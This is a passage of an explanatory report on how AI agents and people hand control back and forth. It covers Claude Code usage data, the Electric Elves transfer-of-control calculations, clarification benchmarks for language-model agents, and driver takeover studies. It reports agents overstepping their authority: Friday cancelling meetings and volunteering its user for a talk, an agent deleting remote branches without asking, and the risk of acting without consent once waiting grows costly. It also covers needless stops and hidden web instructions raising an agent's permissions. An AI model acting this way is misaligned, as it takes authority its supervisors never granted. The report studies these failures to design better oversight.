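A veto takes less work from her because she responds only when she objects. Johnson reports healthier trust in systems that make their changes visible and let people override them quickly. But a veto protects her only if she sees the announcement in time. It suits changes she can reverse, such as a move from editing to testing, but it is a poor way to authorise deleting data while she may be in a meeting.

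### What happened as people used Claude Code

Most of the experiments on starting a level change tested people briefly in a laboratory. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* covers months of use outside the laboratory, when Claude Code still asked for approval by default. People with fewer than 50 sessions used full auto-approval in about 20% of their sessions, and people who had reached 750 sessions used it in over 40%.

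More experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, stopping it in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for users with around ten sessions. A turn is the period from when the agent starts working until it stops. Anthropic interprets both increases as a shift from checking each action beforehand to letting the agent work and stepping in when users see a problem.

This is plausible, but the figures have other explanations. A longer turn gives the user more time to interrupt. If she has a 5% chance of interrupting during one period of work, her chance over two such periods is 1 − 0.95², or 9.75%, even if she watches no more closely. Experienced users may also give the agent harder tasks, as Anthropic acknowledges. The Decoder, a technology news site, concluded more cautiously than Anthropic that experienced users grant more freedom but don't intervene much more often.

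It is also unclear whether experience caused the increase in auto-approval. The people who reach 750 sessions may have liked autonomous agents from the beginning, while more cautious users gave up or used the product less. Anthropic would have to follow the same people over time to separate these explanations.

Between August and December 2025, Anthropic's own employees went from an average of 5.4 interventions per session to 3.3, while the agent's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled. This is compatible with the rise among experienced users, because the employee figure counts interventions per session over time, while the other compares turns by people with different amounts of experience. The models and the product also improved during those months, so the employees may have had less to correct.

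The agent itself started many of the changes in control. On the most complex tasks, Claude Code stopped to ask for clarification more than twice as often as on the simplest tasks, and more often than people interrupted it. It stopped most often to offer a choice between approaches (35% of stops). Another 21% of stops were to gather diagnostic information or test results, 13% to clarify a vague request, 12% to obtain passwords or access, and 11% to get approval for an action. People also often interrupted for reasons unrelated to danger, and in 17% of interruptions the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much.

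The increase in questions suggests that the agent can recognise some of its uncertainty. But Anthropic cautions that the agent may stop at the wrong moments or ask needless questions, and that features such as plan mode may affect how many questions it asks. The agent also asked no questions in the incident with the remote branches.

Anthropic examined 998,481 individual actions by agents that other companies had built on its models. About 0.8% of them, or roughly 8,000, appeared irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. At this rate, an agent that took 500 actions a day would do something irreversible about four times a day. Some of the sampled actions may have been tests with no real effect.

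Anthropic found that 80% of these actions had some form of safeguard, such as restricted permissions, and that a person appeared to be involved in 73%. People had some part in 87% of actions on the simplest tasks but only 67% on the most complex. Approving every step becomes impractical as the number of steps grows, so people may check complex work the least, though it is also the hardest to check.

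Claude classified the actions, the complexity of the tasks and the reasons for stopping, and Anthropic could not read the underlying conversations to check. When Anthropic tested the method on data it could inspect, Claude was nearly always right when it said no person was involved but sometimes said a person was involved when none was, so the 73% figure is probably too high. Claude could also have rated sessions as more complex because they contained many questions, which would inflate the link between questions and complexity. Counting auto-approvals and interruptions does not require this kind of judgement.

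The data come from one company's models and mostly from software work, where people can test the result before they use it. Anthropic expects supervisors may be slower to stop approving each step in fields such as law or medicine, where checking an answer can take as much expertise as producing it. The study does not compare the harm under different levels of autonomy, so it cannot show that experienced users chose the right levels.

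*From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) is an independent survey of 203 developers who used coding agents from various companies. The autonomy they reported granting varied more between developers than between kinds of work. The paper also cites a survey of 448 Microsoft developers, in which those with more experience of AI accepted more autonomy. These differences are a reason to let people set their own level, but they may also mean that some people keep the same habits for safe and dangerous work.

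### Letting the agent lower its autonomy but not raise it

Under one possible rule, the agent may lower its own autonomy at any time, for example by stopping to ask, but only a person may raise it. Claude Code partly works this way. The agent can ask a question at any time, but it cannot change its permission mode in response to a chat request.

None of the experiments on who should start a change tested this rule, so the case for it rests on the harm that mistakes can do. An agent that stops unnecessarily usually wastes time, whereas one that wrongly gives itself permission may delete a colleague's work. The rule also limits what an attacker can do. If the agent could raise its own level, hidden instructions on a web page might cause it to do so. Under the rule, those instructions could still make the agent stop or misuse the authority it already has, but could not give it more.

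The rule needs to cover what happens after the agent stops to ask a question. Suppose a developer has allowed an agent to edit files, and it asks her before changing the login code. If going back to editing freely after she answers counts as raising its autonomy, she has to restore the old level after every question, and an agent that asks often will soon be asking about everything. A better rule lets her set a maximum level. The agent can change its own level up to that maximum, but needs her permission to exceed it.

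A maximum can include permissions for emergencies. The developer might normally forbid the agent to change passwords but allow it to cancel one that it has published by mistake. This gives the agent the authority that Inagaki wanted machines to have in urgent moments, but the agent still cannot get around her limits by inventing an emergency. The program should check that the event has occurred, because an agent that wrongly believes a password has leaked could lock everyone out.

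She can also let another model approve actions, as in Codex's "Approve for me" setting. She has then chosen the arrangement, but no person decides on each action. The rule would still prevent the agent from approving its own actions, but the reviewing model could make a mistake.

Lowering autonomy can cause harm. An agent moving a database should finish the current step or restore the earlier state before stopping. Stopping also gives the supervisor work at a moment she did not choose. If the agent stops because the task has become difficult, she gets the difficult part with little preparation, much like Bainbridge's operator.

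Needless stops can waste hours when nobody is there to answer. Suppose a developer starts an eight-hour job before going to bed, and after 20 minutes the agent asks which of two ways of naming files she prefers. She answers when she gets up, eight hours after starting the job, so the agent has lost 7 hours and 40 minutes over a choice she could have reversed in the morning. It could have picked one, noted the choice and carried on. But Wu and colleagues point out that continuing on a wrong assumption can also create work. If the question had been which customers' records to move, the wait might have been worthwhile.

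A cautious agent may also lead its user to be less careful. If it keeps stopping over trivial choices, she may raise its maximum autonomy level to get her work done, and the higher maximum will also cover dangerous actions. More than half of the survey responses about what would justify greater autonomy called for agents that were bounded, observable or reversible. A designer can improve these properties without making the agent ask more questions.

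Requiring a person to approve a higher level protects her only if she considers the request. In the same survey, 61% of the developers who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code still often approved at least one type of action without looking closely. They might approve a higher maximum level just as quickly. The program should therefore keep this request separate from requests to approve a single command, and show which further actions the change would allow and for how long.

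## Calculating when to ask and how long to wait

An agent that stops to ask a question also has to decide how long to wait for the answer. It shouldn't wait all night to learn how its supervisor wants some files named, but if it gives up after a minute, it will often have interrupted her for nothing. In the early 2000s, researchers studying multi-agent systems worked out how to calculate the waiting time, after a fixed time limit failed in their own office.

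### The mistakes of Electric Elves

Electric Elves was a team of software assistants at the University of Southern California's Information Sciences Institute. Each user in a research group had an assistant called Friday, which rescheduled meetings, volunteered its user for research talks and ordered lunch. It reached its user through a dialog box on a workstation, a handheld organiser or a mobile phone. Its hardest regular decision was whether the user would get to a meeting on time. Colleagues waited in the meeting room if Friday left the question open, but postponing the meeting needlessly disrupted their day.

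The first version of Friday learned from examples when to decide for itself and when to ask. After asking, it waited indefinitely, and colleagues turned up to meetings that nobody had confirmed. The researchers then added a five-minute limit, after which Friday decided. *Towards Adjustable Autonomy for the Real World* (Scerri, Pynadath and Tambe, 2002) describes four failures of this second version. One Friday cancelled a meeting with the division director because it had generalised too far from its examples. Another cancelled the group's weekly research meeting when the five minutes ran out. A third postponed the same meeting almost 50 times, five minutes at a time. The fourth volunteered Tambe for a talk he did not want to give.

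Friday's time limit for an answer was the same for a chat between two colleagues as for an appointment with the director. When the time ran out, Friday had to act on its own, even if it was likely to make a bad decision. Postponing the research meeting by 15 minutes would have given the user longer to answer, but Friday's rules did not compare the harm of a delay with the harm of a mistake.

### Transfer-of-control strategies

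Scerri and colleagues replaced the single handover with a transfer-of-control strategy, a planned sequence of who decides, how long they have, and who decides next if no answer comes. In their notation, H is the human user and A is the agent, so H(5)A means that the agent decides if the user hasn't answered within five minutes. D is an action that allows more time, such as postponing the meeting. Under HDHA, the agent asks the user, postpones the meeting if no answer comes, gives the user more time, and decides for itself if there is still no answer.

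To compare strategies, the agent needs four estimates:

- **Decision quality:** how good a decision by the user or by the agent is likely to be. This is the value of each possible outcome multiplied by its probability, so a small chance of a disastrous mistake can make the quality low.
- **Response time:** the probability that the user will have answered by any given moment.
- **Waiting cost:** the total harm done by leaving the decision open until then.
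- **Buying time:** what a postponement costs, and how far it sets back the growth of the waiting cost.

For a strategy in which the agent asks and takes the decision back at time T, the expected value is

EU(T) = ∫₀ᵀ p(t) [Q_H − W(t)] dt + S(T) [Q_A − W(T)]

Here Q_H and Q_A are the quality of the human's and the agent's decisions, W(t) is the loss from waiting until time t, p(t) is the probability density of an answer at time t, and S(T) is the probability that no answer has come by T. The integral covers cases where the human answers by T, and the last term covers cases where she does not.

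### A worked example

In an invented example, the user's decision is worth 10 points and the agent's is worth 6. The user responds at a random time, with a mean response time of 10 minutes, so the response rate is 0.1 per minute throughout the wait. Waiting t minutes subtracts 0.01t² points, so the first ten minutes subtract 1 point and the next ten subtract another 3. Delay might do increasing harm like this when people are gathering in a meeting room.

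At each moment the agent can compare what it gains and loses by waiting slightly longer. The gain is the response rate times the quality gap, or 0.1 × (10 − 6) = 0.4 points per minute. The loss is the rate at which the total penalty for waiting grows, which is 0.02t points per minute after t minutes. After five minutes the loss is 0.1 points per minute, so the agent should keep waiting. The gain and loss are equal when 0.02t = 0.4, so the agent should take the decision back after 20 minutes. Differentiating the formula for EU(T) and setting the result to zero gives the same rule.

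| Strategy | Expected value |
|---|---|
| The agent decides immediately | 6.0 |
| Ask, and take the decision back after 5 minutes | 7.39 |
| Ask, and take the decision back after 10 minutes | 8.0 |
| Ask, and take the decision back after 20 minutes | 8.27 |
| Ask, and wait indefinitely | 8.0 |

The user answers within 20 minutes 86% of the time, so the agent seldom has to decide. Taking the decision back is worth only 0.27 points more on average than waiting indefinitely, because it matters only in the other 14% of cases, where a long silence would have lost many points.

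The 20-minute limit depends on a waiting cost that accelerates. If the waiting cost is constant at, say, 0.3 points a minute, the agent gains 0.4 and loses 0.3 every minute it waits, so it should wait indefinitely, for an expected value of 7. At 0.5 points a minute, it loses more than it gains from the start, so it should never ask. No constant waiting cost makes it right to ask and then give up after a while, except exactly 0.4, where every time limit is equally good. Scerri and colleagues prove more generally that if the waiting cost does not accelerate and the response rate stays constant, an agent that was right to ask is right to go on waiting.

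Suppose the agent can postpone the meeting after 20 minutes without a reply, so that the penalty for waiting grows slowly again, as it did at first. The agent is then in the same position as when it first asked, and asking was worth 2.27 points more than deciding immediately. It should therefore postpone if the penalty for doing so is less than 2.27 points. If the penalty is 1 point for the first postponement, 2 for the second and 4 for the third, the agent should postpone at most twice. The Friday agent that moved a meeting almost 50 times had no such penalty in its rules.

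### How Friday chose a strategy

Friday's problem was more complicated in practice because its user moved around, and a strategy that suited her at her desk could become wrong when she left the building. The researchers estimated that people took five minutes on average to answer a dialog box at their workstation, an hour to answer on the handheld organiser, and two days to decide whether to give a talk.

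The researchers therefore used a Markov decision process, a model of a situation that changes in steps, partly by chance and partly through the agent's actions. Each state described one possible situation, for example that the meeting starts in ten minutes, the user is away from the department and has not answered, and nobody has postponed the meeting. The model for one meeting had about 2,800 states. In each state, Friday could ask, wait, postpone the meeting, or announce that the user would or would not attend. The model also contained the probability of each next state and a reward that combined decision quality with penalties for waiting, asking and postponing.

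A standard procedure then finds the best action in every state, based on what could follow. In the invented example, with steps of five minutes, waiting from minute 15 to minute 20 raises the expected value by 0.21 points, while waiting from minute 20 to minute 25 lowers it by 0.18. The best action is therefore to wait at minute 15 and decide at minute 20. Because the procedure produces an action for every state, Friday could change its strategy when its user walked out of the office.

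### How well it worked

Ten people used Electric Elves between June and December 2000, and their assistants monitored nearly 700 meetings. For most users, about half of the meetings were delayed, and the assistants usually decided at least half of those delays on their own. The software chose the speaker in five of seven auctions for a research talk. Scerri and colleagues report that the new version never repeated any of the four serious failures and its remaining mistakes were mostly small, such as asking a few minutes earlier than necessary.

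This evidence is encouraging but weak. The researchers were among the users, they compared the new version only with one that had failed, and they knew which failures to prevent. For example, they made a fourth postponement of the same meeting impossible. Some users also adapted to the assistant by coming a minute or two early so it would not assume they were late and delay the meeting.

For a small meeting with the user in her office, the calculated value of Friday's strategy was 14.8 if it decided immediately, 41.9 if it asked and later took the decision back, and −277 if it waited indefinitely. For a large meeting with the user away from the department, asking first was worth no more than deciding immediately. These values depend on the researchers' own estimates and on their assumption that the harm from waiting rises exponentially, so they don't measure actual harm in the office.

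When the researchers generated random groups of decision-makers, the best strategy involved more than one transfer of control in 70% of cases. But for closing the auctions, where the costs and the pattern of bids hardly varied, they replaced the decision process with three lines of code. On three recorded auctions, the short version closed the bidding at nearly the same time as the full process. A designer whose agent asks similar questions under similar conditions may also need only one well-chosen time limit.

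### Whether to ask at all

Eric Horvitz, a researcher at Microsoft, had approached the problem differently in 1999. His prototype LookOut helped people manage their calendars. It could act, do nothing or open a dialogue with the user. As Scerri and colleagues describe it, the choice depended mainly on the probability p that the user had the goal the action would serve. The invented values below show how this produces two thresholds.

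| | She wants the action | She does not want it |
|---|---|---|
| Act | 10 | −10 |
| Ask | 6 | −2 |
| Do nothing | 0 | 0 |

Acting has an expected value of 10p − 10(1 − p), or 20p − 10, and asking has an expected value of 8p − 2. Asking is better than doing nothing when p is above 0.25, and acting is better than asking when p is above about 0.67, so the agent should ask only when p is between these two thresholds.

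If the user is busy and the penalty for asking her a question is 3 points higher, asking is never the best choice, and the agent should act whenever p is above 0.5. That may be reasonable for adding an appointment to a calendar. But if the penalty for an unwanted action is 100 points, asking is best when p is between about 0.63 and 0.93, even when she is busy.

LookOut was built for a user at a workstation, and its calculation did not account for late or missing answers. Its thresholds determine whether a question is worth asking, while a transfer-of-control strategy also specifies what to do if nobody replies.

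Mirsky and colleagues mention later extensions for time-critical decisions and for actions that the agent can interrupt. Nathan Schurr, Janusz Marecki and Milind Tambe developed one of these extensions in 2009 for disaster response. They planned in continuous time because earlier models divided time into steps, which made the timing of urgent decisions inaccurate. They also stopped assuming that a person's answer is final. If a fire commander's decision looks wrong to the agent, raising the disagreement may improve the decision, but the fire spreads in the meantime. Suppose there is a 30% chance that a discussion would improve the outcome by 4 points, which is an average gain of 1.2 points. If each minute of discussion lowers the outcome by 0.4 points, a two-minute discussion is worthwhile, but a five-minute one is not.

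### When language-model agents ask

All of these calculations assume that the agent has already identified a question it could ask, but experiments from 2026 suggest that language-model agents often fail to identify one.

In *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* (2026), Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues removed or obscured information in 300 programming and database tasks. For example, an agent might have to count the "quick pit stops" in a set of motor races without being told what "quick" meant. Each task had three to five such gaps, and the agent could ask a simulated person about them. The table shows the share of tasks each model solved in at least one of three attempts.

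| Model | Database tasks, full information | Database tasks, asking allowed | Programming tasks, full information | Programming tasks, asking allowed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 90.7% | 39.3% | 69.1% | 9.4% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 88.7% | 35.3% | 84.7% | 5.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 86.0% | 17.3% | 67.3% | 1.3% |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 86.0% | 5.3% | 67.3% | 2.0% |

The test is deliberately strict, so an agent that finds four out of five gaps still fails. But the models also missed many individual gaps. On the database tasks, GPT-5.3-Codex asked about only 14% of the gaps. Gemini found 59%, but barely a third of its questions were relevant. These models date from early 2026, and newer ones may do better.

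An agent usually has to do some work before it can see what is missing, so asking all its questions at the beginning would not solve the problem. When Claude could read the description of a database task but not look at the database, the share of gaps it found fell from 61% to 11%.

For some questions, though, the agent cannot work for long without an answer. Gulati, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right*, gave agents incomplete instructions and supplied the missing information at fixed points during the work. They used 84 of the tasks created for *LHAW* (2026), a benchmark of incomplete instructions. On one set of tool-use tasks, counting the best of three attempts, agents succeeded 40% of the time if they never learned the missing goal and 80% of the time if they had full instructions. Agents that learned the goal 10% of the way through succeeded 78% of the time.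 At 30% of the way through, the success rate fell to 50%, and at 70% the information no longer helped.

Other information stayed useful for longer. Learning which data to use still helped a little halfway through the task. On software repairs, agents that learned a missing rule near the end succeeded 68% of the time, compared with 56% for agents that never learned it. This contradicts the claim in the paper's summary that any clarification after the midpoint is worse than none. Some results come from only a handful of tasks, so the general pattern is more reliable than the exact percentages.

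When the researchers let the models decide whether and when to ask, GPT-5.2 asked in 52% of sessions, Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 23% and Gemini 3 Flash in none. On average, GPT-5.2 asked its first question 43% of the way through and Claude halfway through, which is late for a question about the goal. An agent could do better by first exploring without changing anything, as in Claude Code's plan mode, and asking about the goal before it starts to build.

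The program around the model also affects this. *AM-Bench* (2026) estimates that answers to agents' questions would raise success by about 15 percentage points when the goal is unclear. One agent program, NullClaw, was 2.3 points behind Codex without clarification but would be an estimated 6.4 points ahead if its questions were answered. These gains were not measured in agents that received answers.

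Telling a model to ask when it is unsure may not be enough. Li, Wu and Meng (2026), in *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?*, found that with instructions alone, models either asked about every request or asked questions too vague to recover the missing information. Training models to ask works better. An agent trained for *CLEAT* (2026) asked for clarification on 85.6% of vague instructions and correctly judged whether to ask 84% of the time. The model trained for *Asking What Matters* (2026) matched GPT-5 on software tasks while asking an average of 3.0 questions instead of 5.1. Its training rewarded questions that mattered to the task and that a user could probably answer.

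Few of these experiments account for the person's time. Trinh and colleagues simulated the person with a language model that was always available, and their score penalises irrelevant questions but not slow answers. *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction* (2026) comes closer to the older models by training assistants to work within the effort a user chooses to spend on questions.

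### What the agent would have to know

The rule for taking a decision back is only as reliable as the estimates it uses. In the worked example, one wrong estimate can make asking worse than not asking.

| What the agent gets wrong | When it takes the decision back | Actual expected value |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 20 minutes | 8.27 |
| It rates its own decision at 9 instead of 6 | 5 minutes | 7.39 |
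| It rates the user's decision at 10, but she is distracted and her decision is worth 7 | 20 minutes | 5.68 |
| It expects an answer in 10 minutes on average, but the true mean is 60 | 20 minutes | 3.92 |

An overconfident agent stops waiting too early for a person's answer, and if it sees no difference between its decision and the person's, it never asks. Trinh and colleagues found this kind of error when models held wrong beliefs without noticing that anything was missing. *Knowing When to Ask for Help* (2026) applies similar mathematics to a model that passes difficult work to a stronger model. In simulations, the method did well when the first model estimated its own success accurately and failed when it did not. The paper leaves open whether current language models' estimates are accurate enough.

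The quality of the user's decision is no easier to estimate. Electric Elves treated any answer she gave as correct, which is reasonable when the question is whether she will attend a meeting. But a developer who is asked about a database command may not know the answer, or may click "allow" without reading. *From Proposal to Execution* (Shekhar, Jeanpierre and Mouaddib, 2026) proposes a decision process whose state includes the person's attention, so that a suggestion can lead to a different outcome when attention is low. The agent would still need a way to tell how attentive the user is.

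Response time seems easier to estimate because a program can record it. In *Learning to Wait* (2025), language models learned from experience to predict delays in a simulated computer system, but people's delays are less regular. The worked example assumes that a user who hasn't yet answered is as likely to do so in the thirtieth minute as in the first, whereas in practice a long silence suggests that she has gone out.

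Suppose she is equally likely to be at her desk, where she takes five minutes on average to respond, or out for the day. At first the response rate is 0.1 per minute, the same as before. After ten minutes of silence, the probability that she is at her desk has fallen from 50% to 12%, and the response rate to about 0.02. With the same qualities and waiting penalty as before, the agent should take the decision back after about seven minutes instead of 20. A falling response rate also creates a time limit when the penalty is the same for every minute of waiting. If it is 0.2 points a minute, the agent should give up after about five and a half minutes, whereas with a constant response rate it would wait indefinitely.

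Waiting does less harm when the agent can turn to other useful tasks in the meantime. If it instead continues with work that depends on the answer, the answer becomes less useful the later it arrives, as Gulati and colleagues' results for missing goals show. Pausing that part of the work delays the task but keeps the answer useful. Many organisations can accept some delay. In the survey for *Measuring Agents in Production* (2025), 66% of deployed agents could take minutes or longer to respond.

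People also get several questions at once. Scerri and colleagues modelled each decision separately, but pointed out that sending a user many decisions makes a prompt answer to any of them less likely. If five agents each estimate a ten-minute wait and then ask the same developer at once, all five estimates will be wrong. *Adjustable Autonomy in the Context of Coordination* (Scerri, Sycara and Tambe, 2004) adapted the strategies to large groups of uncrewed aircraft with only a few people to consult. A small program carried each decision around the group until it either got a person's input or made the decision itself.

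Nobody is likely to have exact numbers for an agent's everyday questions, so the calculation is more useful for setting rough limits by type of question and noticing when a limit is badly wrong. For example, a company that finds its developers take an hour to answer on their phones can see that a 20-minute limit mostly adds delay.

### When silence must not count as consent

The calculation assumes that the agent asks a question to get a better decision. This is true of the question about file names, because the developer has already authorised the agent to create the files, so it can choose a name if she does not answer. An agent uses an approval prompt to get authority it lacks. If it asks to delete a colleague's branch and gets no answer for 20 minutes, it is still not authorised to delete the branch.

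An agent that applied the formula to such a request could act without consent because the penalty for waiting had grown too high. In Scerri and colleagues' experiments, as the penalty for keeping meeting attendees waiting rose, Friday at first asked more often and then less often. When the penalty was very high, it acted on its own even though its decisions were poor, because the risk of a slow reply was too great. That is a sensible compromise for a meeting, but an agent that followed the same logic with a production database would be most likely to act without permission when the pressure was greatest.

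An agent should therefore never take a decision back from its supervisor when the action goes beyond what she has authorised, or when she has reserved the decision for herself. Under the rule for weighing risk against the burden of asking, the same applies when a mistake would do serious, irreversible harm, unless she approved the action for that situation in advance. Adding a penalty for such an action to the calculation isn't enough, because with a penalty of 100 points, the agent would still go ahead once the expected loss from waiting exceeded 100 points.

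Electric Elves had a better mechanism, which let users forbid particular actions in particular situations. Some users prohibited their assistants from moving meetings to lunchtime or from making certain decisions without asking. The planning procedure put these prohibitions ahead of any gain in expected value. It also avoided steps that might lead to a situation where every action was forbidden.

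An agent that may not decide in the supervisor's place can still stop waiting at some point, drop the action and leave things in a safe state. If dropping the action is worth 3 points in the worked example, the quality gap is 7 and the same rule gives a waiting limit of 0.1 × 7 / 0.02, or 35 minutes. The expected value is 8.06, compared with 8.27 if the agent could make the decision itself. Requiring the supervisor's consent lowers this by only 0.21 points because she nearly always answers within 35 minutes. If she were usually away, the loss would be much larger, and she would have a good reason to settle the question before she left.

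## Estimating what a handover to a person costs

Whether an agent should ask a question depends partly on how much of a person's time the question takes. The earlier rule for when to ask used 0.25 minutes, the 15 seconds a developer needs to read and answer a prompt. But she also has to stop what she was doing, work out what the agent has done so far, and find her place in her own work afterwards. Suppose all of this takes four minutes. An action with a 0.001 chance of losing her 1,000 minutes has an average loss of one minute, so the agent should ask first if asking takes 15 seconds of her time, but proceed without asking if it takes four minutes.

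The most careful measurements of a handover come from research on cars that steer and brake by themselves until they reach a situation they cannot handle. Thousands of people have taken part in these experiments, nearly all in simulators. There is much less evidence on people taking work back from an AI agent.

### The steps of a handover

| Step | A driver | A developer supervising an agent |
|---|---|---|
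| Notice the request | Hears a tone | Sees a notification |
| Leave the current task | Puts down a tablet | Breaks off an email |
| Rebuild situation awareness | Looks at the road and mirrors | Reads what the agent did and checks the files |
| Decide | Chooses between braking and changing lanes | Chooses whether to allow, refuse or redirect |
| Act | Turns the wheel | Answers, or edits the code herself |
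| Return to stable performance | Holds the lane steadily | Works on the code fluently, or gets back into her email |

The steps can overlap or happen out of order. A driver may brake to give herself time to understand the situation. A developer may click "allow" and then read the command.

Most driving studies report the takeover time, which runs from the car's request to the driver's first deliberate steering or braking. Some researchers end the measurement earlier, for example when the driver's hands are back on the wheel, according to *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions*, a review of 100 articles by Liang, Calvert and van Lint (2026). The time until the hands are on the wheel hardly changes between situations, perhaps because reaching for the wheel is close to a reflex. In a 2014 experiment by Gold and Bengler, drivers first looked at the road after 0.7 to 0.9 seconds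 and had their hands on the wheel after 1.5 to 1.8 seconds.

A quick response to a handover signal doesn't show that the driver is ready. Venturer's *Literature Review of Handover Issues*, written for a British project on driverless cars, describes a 2009 experiment by Merat and Jamson in which drivers responded to the signal immediately but braked less effectively than people who had been driving manually, because they were less aware of the situation. Feng (2026), in *Human-Aware Agentic Driving*, distinguishes between looking at the road, understanding the scene and being able to control the car, and notes that these develop at different rates. A driver who glances up from a film and answers "I'm ready" may have understood the scene, or may only be responding to the car's request.

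### Five or seven seconds of warning

Gold, Damböck and colleagues (*Take over!*, 2013) put 32 BMW employees in a simulated automated car travelling at 120 kilometres an hour and gave them a visual search task on a screen. They told the participants that the automation was flawless and that they need not watch it unless it signalled them. After about 14 minutes, a tone and an icon signalled the driver to take over. The car was then either five or seven seconds away from an accident scene in its lane, which the vehicle ahead had hidden until that moment. The driver could brake or move into the middle lane, which was free. Another 17 employees drove the same route by hand, with no warning sound.

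Drivers who had five seconds of warning reacted sooner than drivers who had seven. They first braked after 2.06 seconds on average and first steered after 2.27, compared with 3.10 and 3.65 for the drivers with seven seconds. But they also checked their mirrors less and braked more, and three of them stopped completely without need or swerved onto the hard shoulder. Comparing the two warnings by takeover time alone would therefore wrongly favor the shorter one.

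Seven seconds was also too little time for drivers taking over from automation. Their peak acceleration from braking or swerving averaged 5.67 metres per second squared, against 1.78 for manual drivers who had seven seconds to respond to the same crash. It was also nearly twice the 2.89 of manual drivers who had only five seconds, although the drivers with automation had more time left after their first response than those manual drivers did. Gold and colleagues concluded that two extra seconds could not make up for having been out of the loop. Most of the drivers with automation did not look over their shoulder before changing lanes, so they could have hit a car in the blind spot.

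After exclusions, the analysis covered only 28 drivers with automation and 13 without, including just five who drove by hand in the five-second condition. Acceleration differed significantly between automated and manual driving, but not between the two warning lengths.

### Handovers without time pressure

Many handovers are not urgent. For example, a driver may have to take over because the car has reached its motorway exit. Eriksson and Stanton (2017), in *Take-over time in highly automated vehicles*, tested non-urgent handovers with 26 drivers, who either monitored the automation or read a newspaper. The drivers took between 1.9 and 25.7 seconds to resume control, according to the University of Southampton's *‘Takeover time’ in driverless cars crucial to safety* (2017). When they were reading, they took longer and their times varied more. The requests came 30 to 45 seconds apart, so the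 drivers had good reason to expect them. Someone who had been reading for an hour might take even longer.

*Rolling out the red (and green) carpet* (Eriksson, Petermeijer and colleagues) reports a median difference of 2.1 to 3.5 seconds between relaxed and urgent handovers, depending on what else the driver was doing. Not all of that difference is effort, since a driver who sees no danger may finish reading a paragraph before taking over. Takeover time can therefore overstate the work involved in a handover. In an emergency, however, it leaves out much of that work, because people act before they are ready.

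The Southampton engineers warn against giving every driver the time that an average driver needs. If a car allows seven seconds, as in some of the emergency studies, a driver who needs 20 has to rush. Rushing may make her swerve or brake hard, so the handover can create danger even on an empty stretch of road.

### How long the steering takes to settle

In *Transition to manual*, Merat, Jamson and colleagues (2014) kept measuring for a minute after the automation switched off. They analysed data from 37 experienced drivers on a simulated motorway. In one drive, the automation switched off every six minutes and came back a minute later. In another, it switched off whenever the driver had looked away from the centre of the road for ten seconds. In both drives, drivers took about 35 to 40 seconds to stabilise their position in the lane.

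By comparison, the meta-analysis *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) reports an average takeover time of 2.72 seconds. Steering therefore took more than ten times as long to settle as drivers typically take to make their first input. The comparison is rough because the figures come from different experiments, and traffic also matters. *Getting the driver back into the loop* cites earlier research in which drivers could steady the car within a few seconds in simple traffic, though tactical decisions benefited from a longer handover.

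After about the first ten seconds, drivers also steered more steadily if the automation had switched off on schedule than if it had switched off because they were looking away. They could prepare for a scheduled change, but the attention trigger returned control when they were least prepared. NASA's brain-activity loop also returned the task when engagement fell. That did little harm in a simple tracking task, but someone who has stopped following traffic, or an agent's work, needs time to catch up.

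By the third switch-off, about half of the drivers in Merat's study had learned to keep their head and eyes towards the centre of the road, which kept the automation running. A driver can do that without thinking about the traffic.

### What slows people down

Zhang and colleagues collected 520 average takeover times, ranging from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds, from 129 studies with 4,556 participants. The longest came from an experiment that gave drivers a 60-second countdown, so they had little reason to hurry. Many of the studies compared two conditions directly, and the table shows the average differences.

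| Comparison | Change in average takeover time |
|---|---|
| A long rather than a short time before the automation's limit | 1.35 seconds slower |
| Holding a device rather than having free hands | 1.33 seconds slower |
| A visual task without a device in the hands, rather than no task | 0.29 seconds slower |
| The second takeover rather than the first | 1.00 second faster |
| A request rather than none | 0.58 seconds faster |
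| Eyes closed rather than alert (five or fewer studies) | 1.19 seconds slower |
| A sound rather than only a visual signal (five or fewer studies) | 1.41 seconds faster |

In the meta-analysis's combined model, demanding mental tasks had no significant effect on takeover time. This is reassuring only if preoccupied drivers also drive well after taking over, which the data cannot show. Martens and Zhang (2020), in *Transition from automated to manual driving*, point out that the meta-analysis covers takeover time but not quality. They add that individual drivers could have taken much longer than the averages, and that these outliers include collisions. Conditions that raised the average takeover time also tended to widen the spread of times, so the slowest drivers need the most extra time in situations that are already slow.

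People were a second faster on their second handover, but they seldom have to take over from reliable automation, so they get little practice, as Bainbridge observed of plant operators. Most of these experiments held the handovers in a single session, so the results probably overstate how prepared people would be after weeks without one.

Takeover times may be shorter in real cars. Liang and colleagues calculated an average of 1.14 seconds for 1,143 takeovers reported by four manufacturers. The drivers were probably company test drivers who were watching the road, so the average is a poor guide to how quickly someone reading a newspaper would take over.

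The 2026 review mainly adds guidance on how much time a car should allow for a takeover, rather than on how quickly people respond. Liang and colleagues conclude that no fixed allowance suits every driver and situation, and propose that the car predict the takeover time and add a buffer. Results improve as the buffer grows, up to a point, but drivers may ignore a very early request because it can look like a false alarm. In ten studies that recommended an allowance, the average takeover time was 2.65 seconds and the buffer was another 6.00 seconds, so most of the allowance was for what comes after the first response.

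The six-second average is probably low. Eight of the ten studies recommended the longest allowance they tested or a longer one, so testing longer allowances might have raised the average.

### Why people resume badly after high automation

*The Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problem and Level of Control in Automation* (Mica Endsley and Esin Kiris, 1995) reports an experiment that distinguishes seeing information from understanding it. Participants made navigation decisions with an expert system, a program that applies stored rules to recommend or make a choice. The level of automation ranged from no help to full control by the program. When the program failed, participants had to decide alone.

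People who had worked with full automation took longer to decide after the failure and had lower situation awareness. They knew the basic facts about as well as the others, but understood less well what those facts meant for the task. These effects were smaller at intermediate levels of automation, where the person still took part in the decision. Endsley and Kiris thought the most likely cause was the shift from active to passive processing. Someone who watches a program choose a route sees the same information as someone who chooses it herself, but doesn't have to use that information to make a decision.

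This was a single laboratory task, so it is better evidence for the mechanism than for the size of the loss. The mechanism matters for AI agents because many keep a full log of their commands, and a developer can read all of it and still lack the understanding she would have gained by choosing the commands herself.

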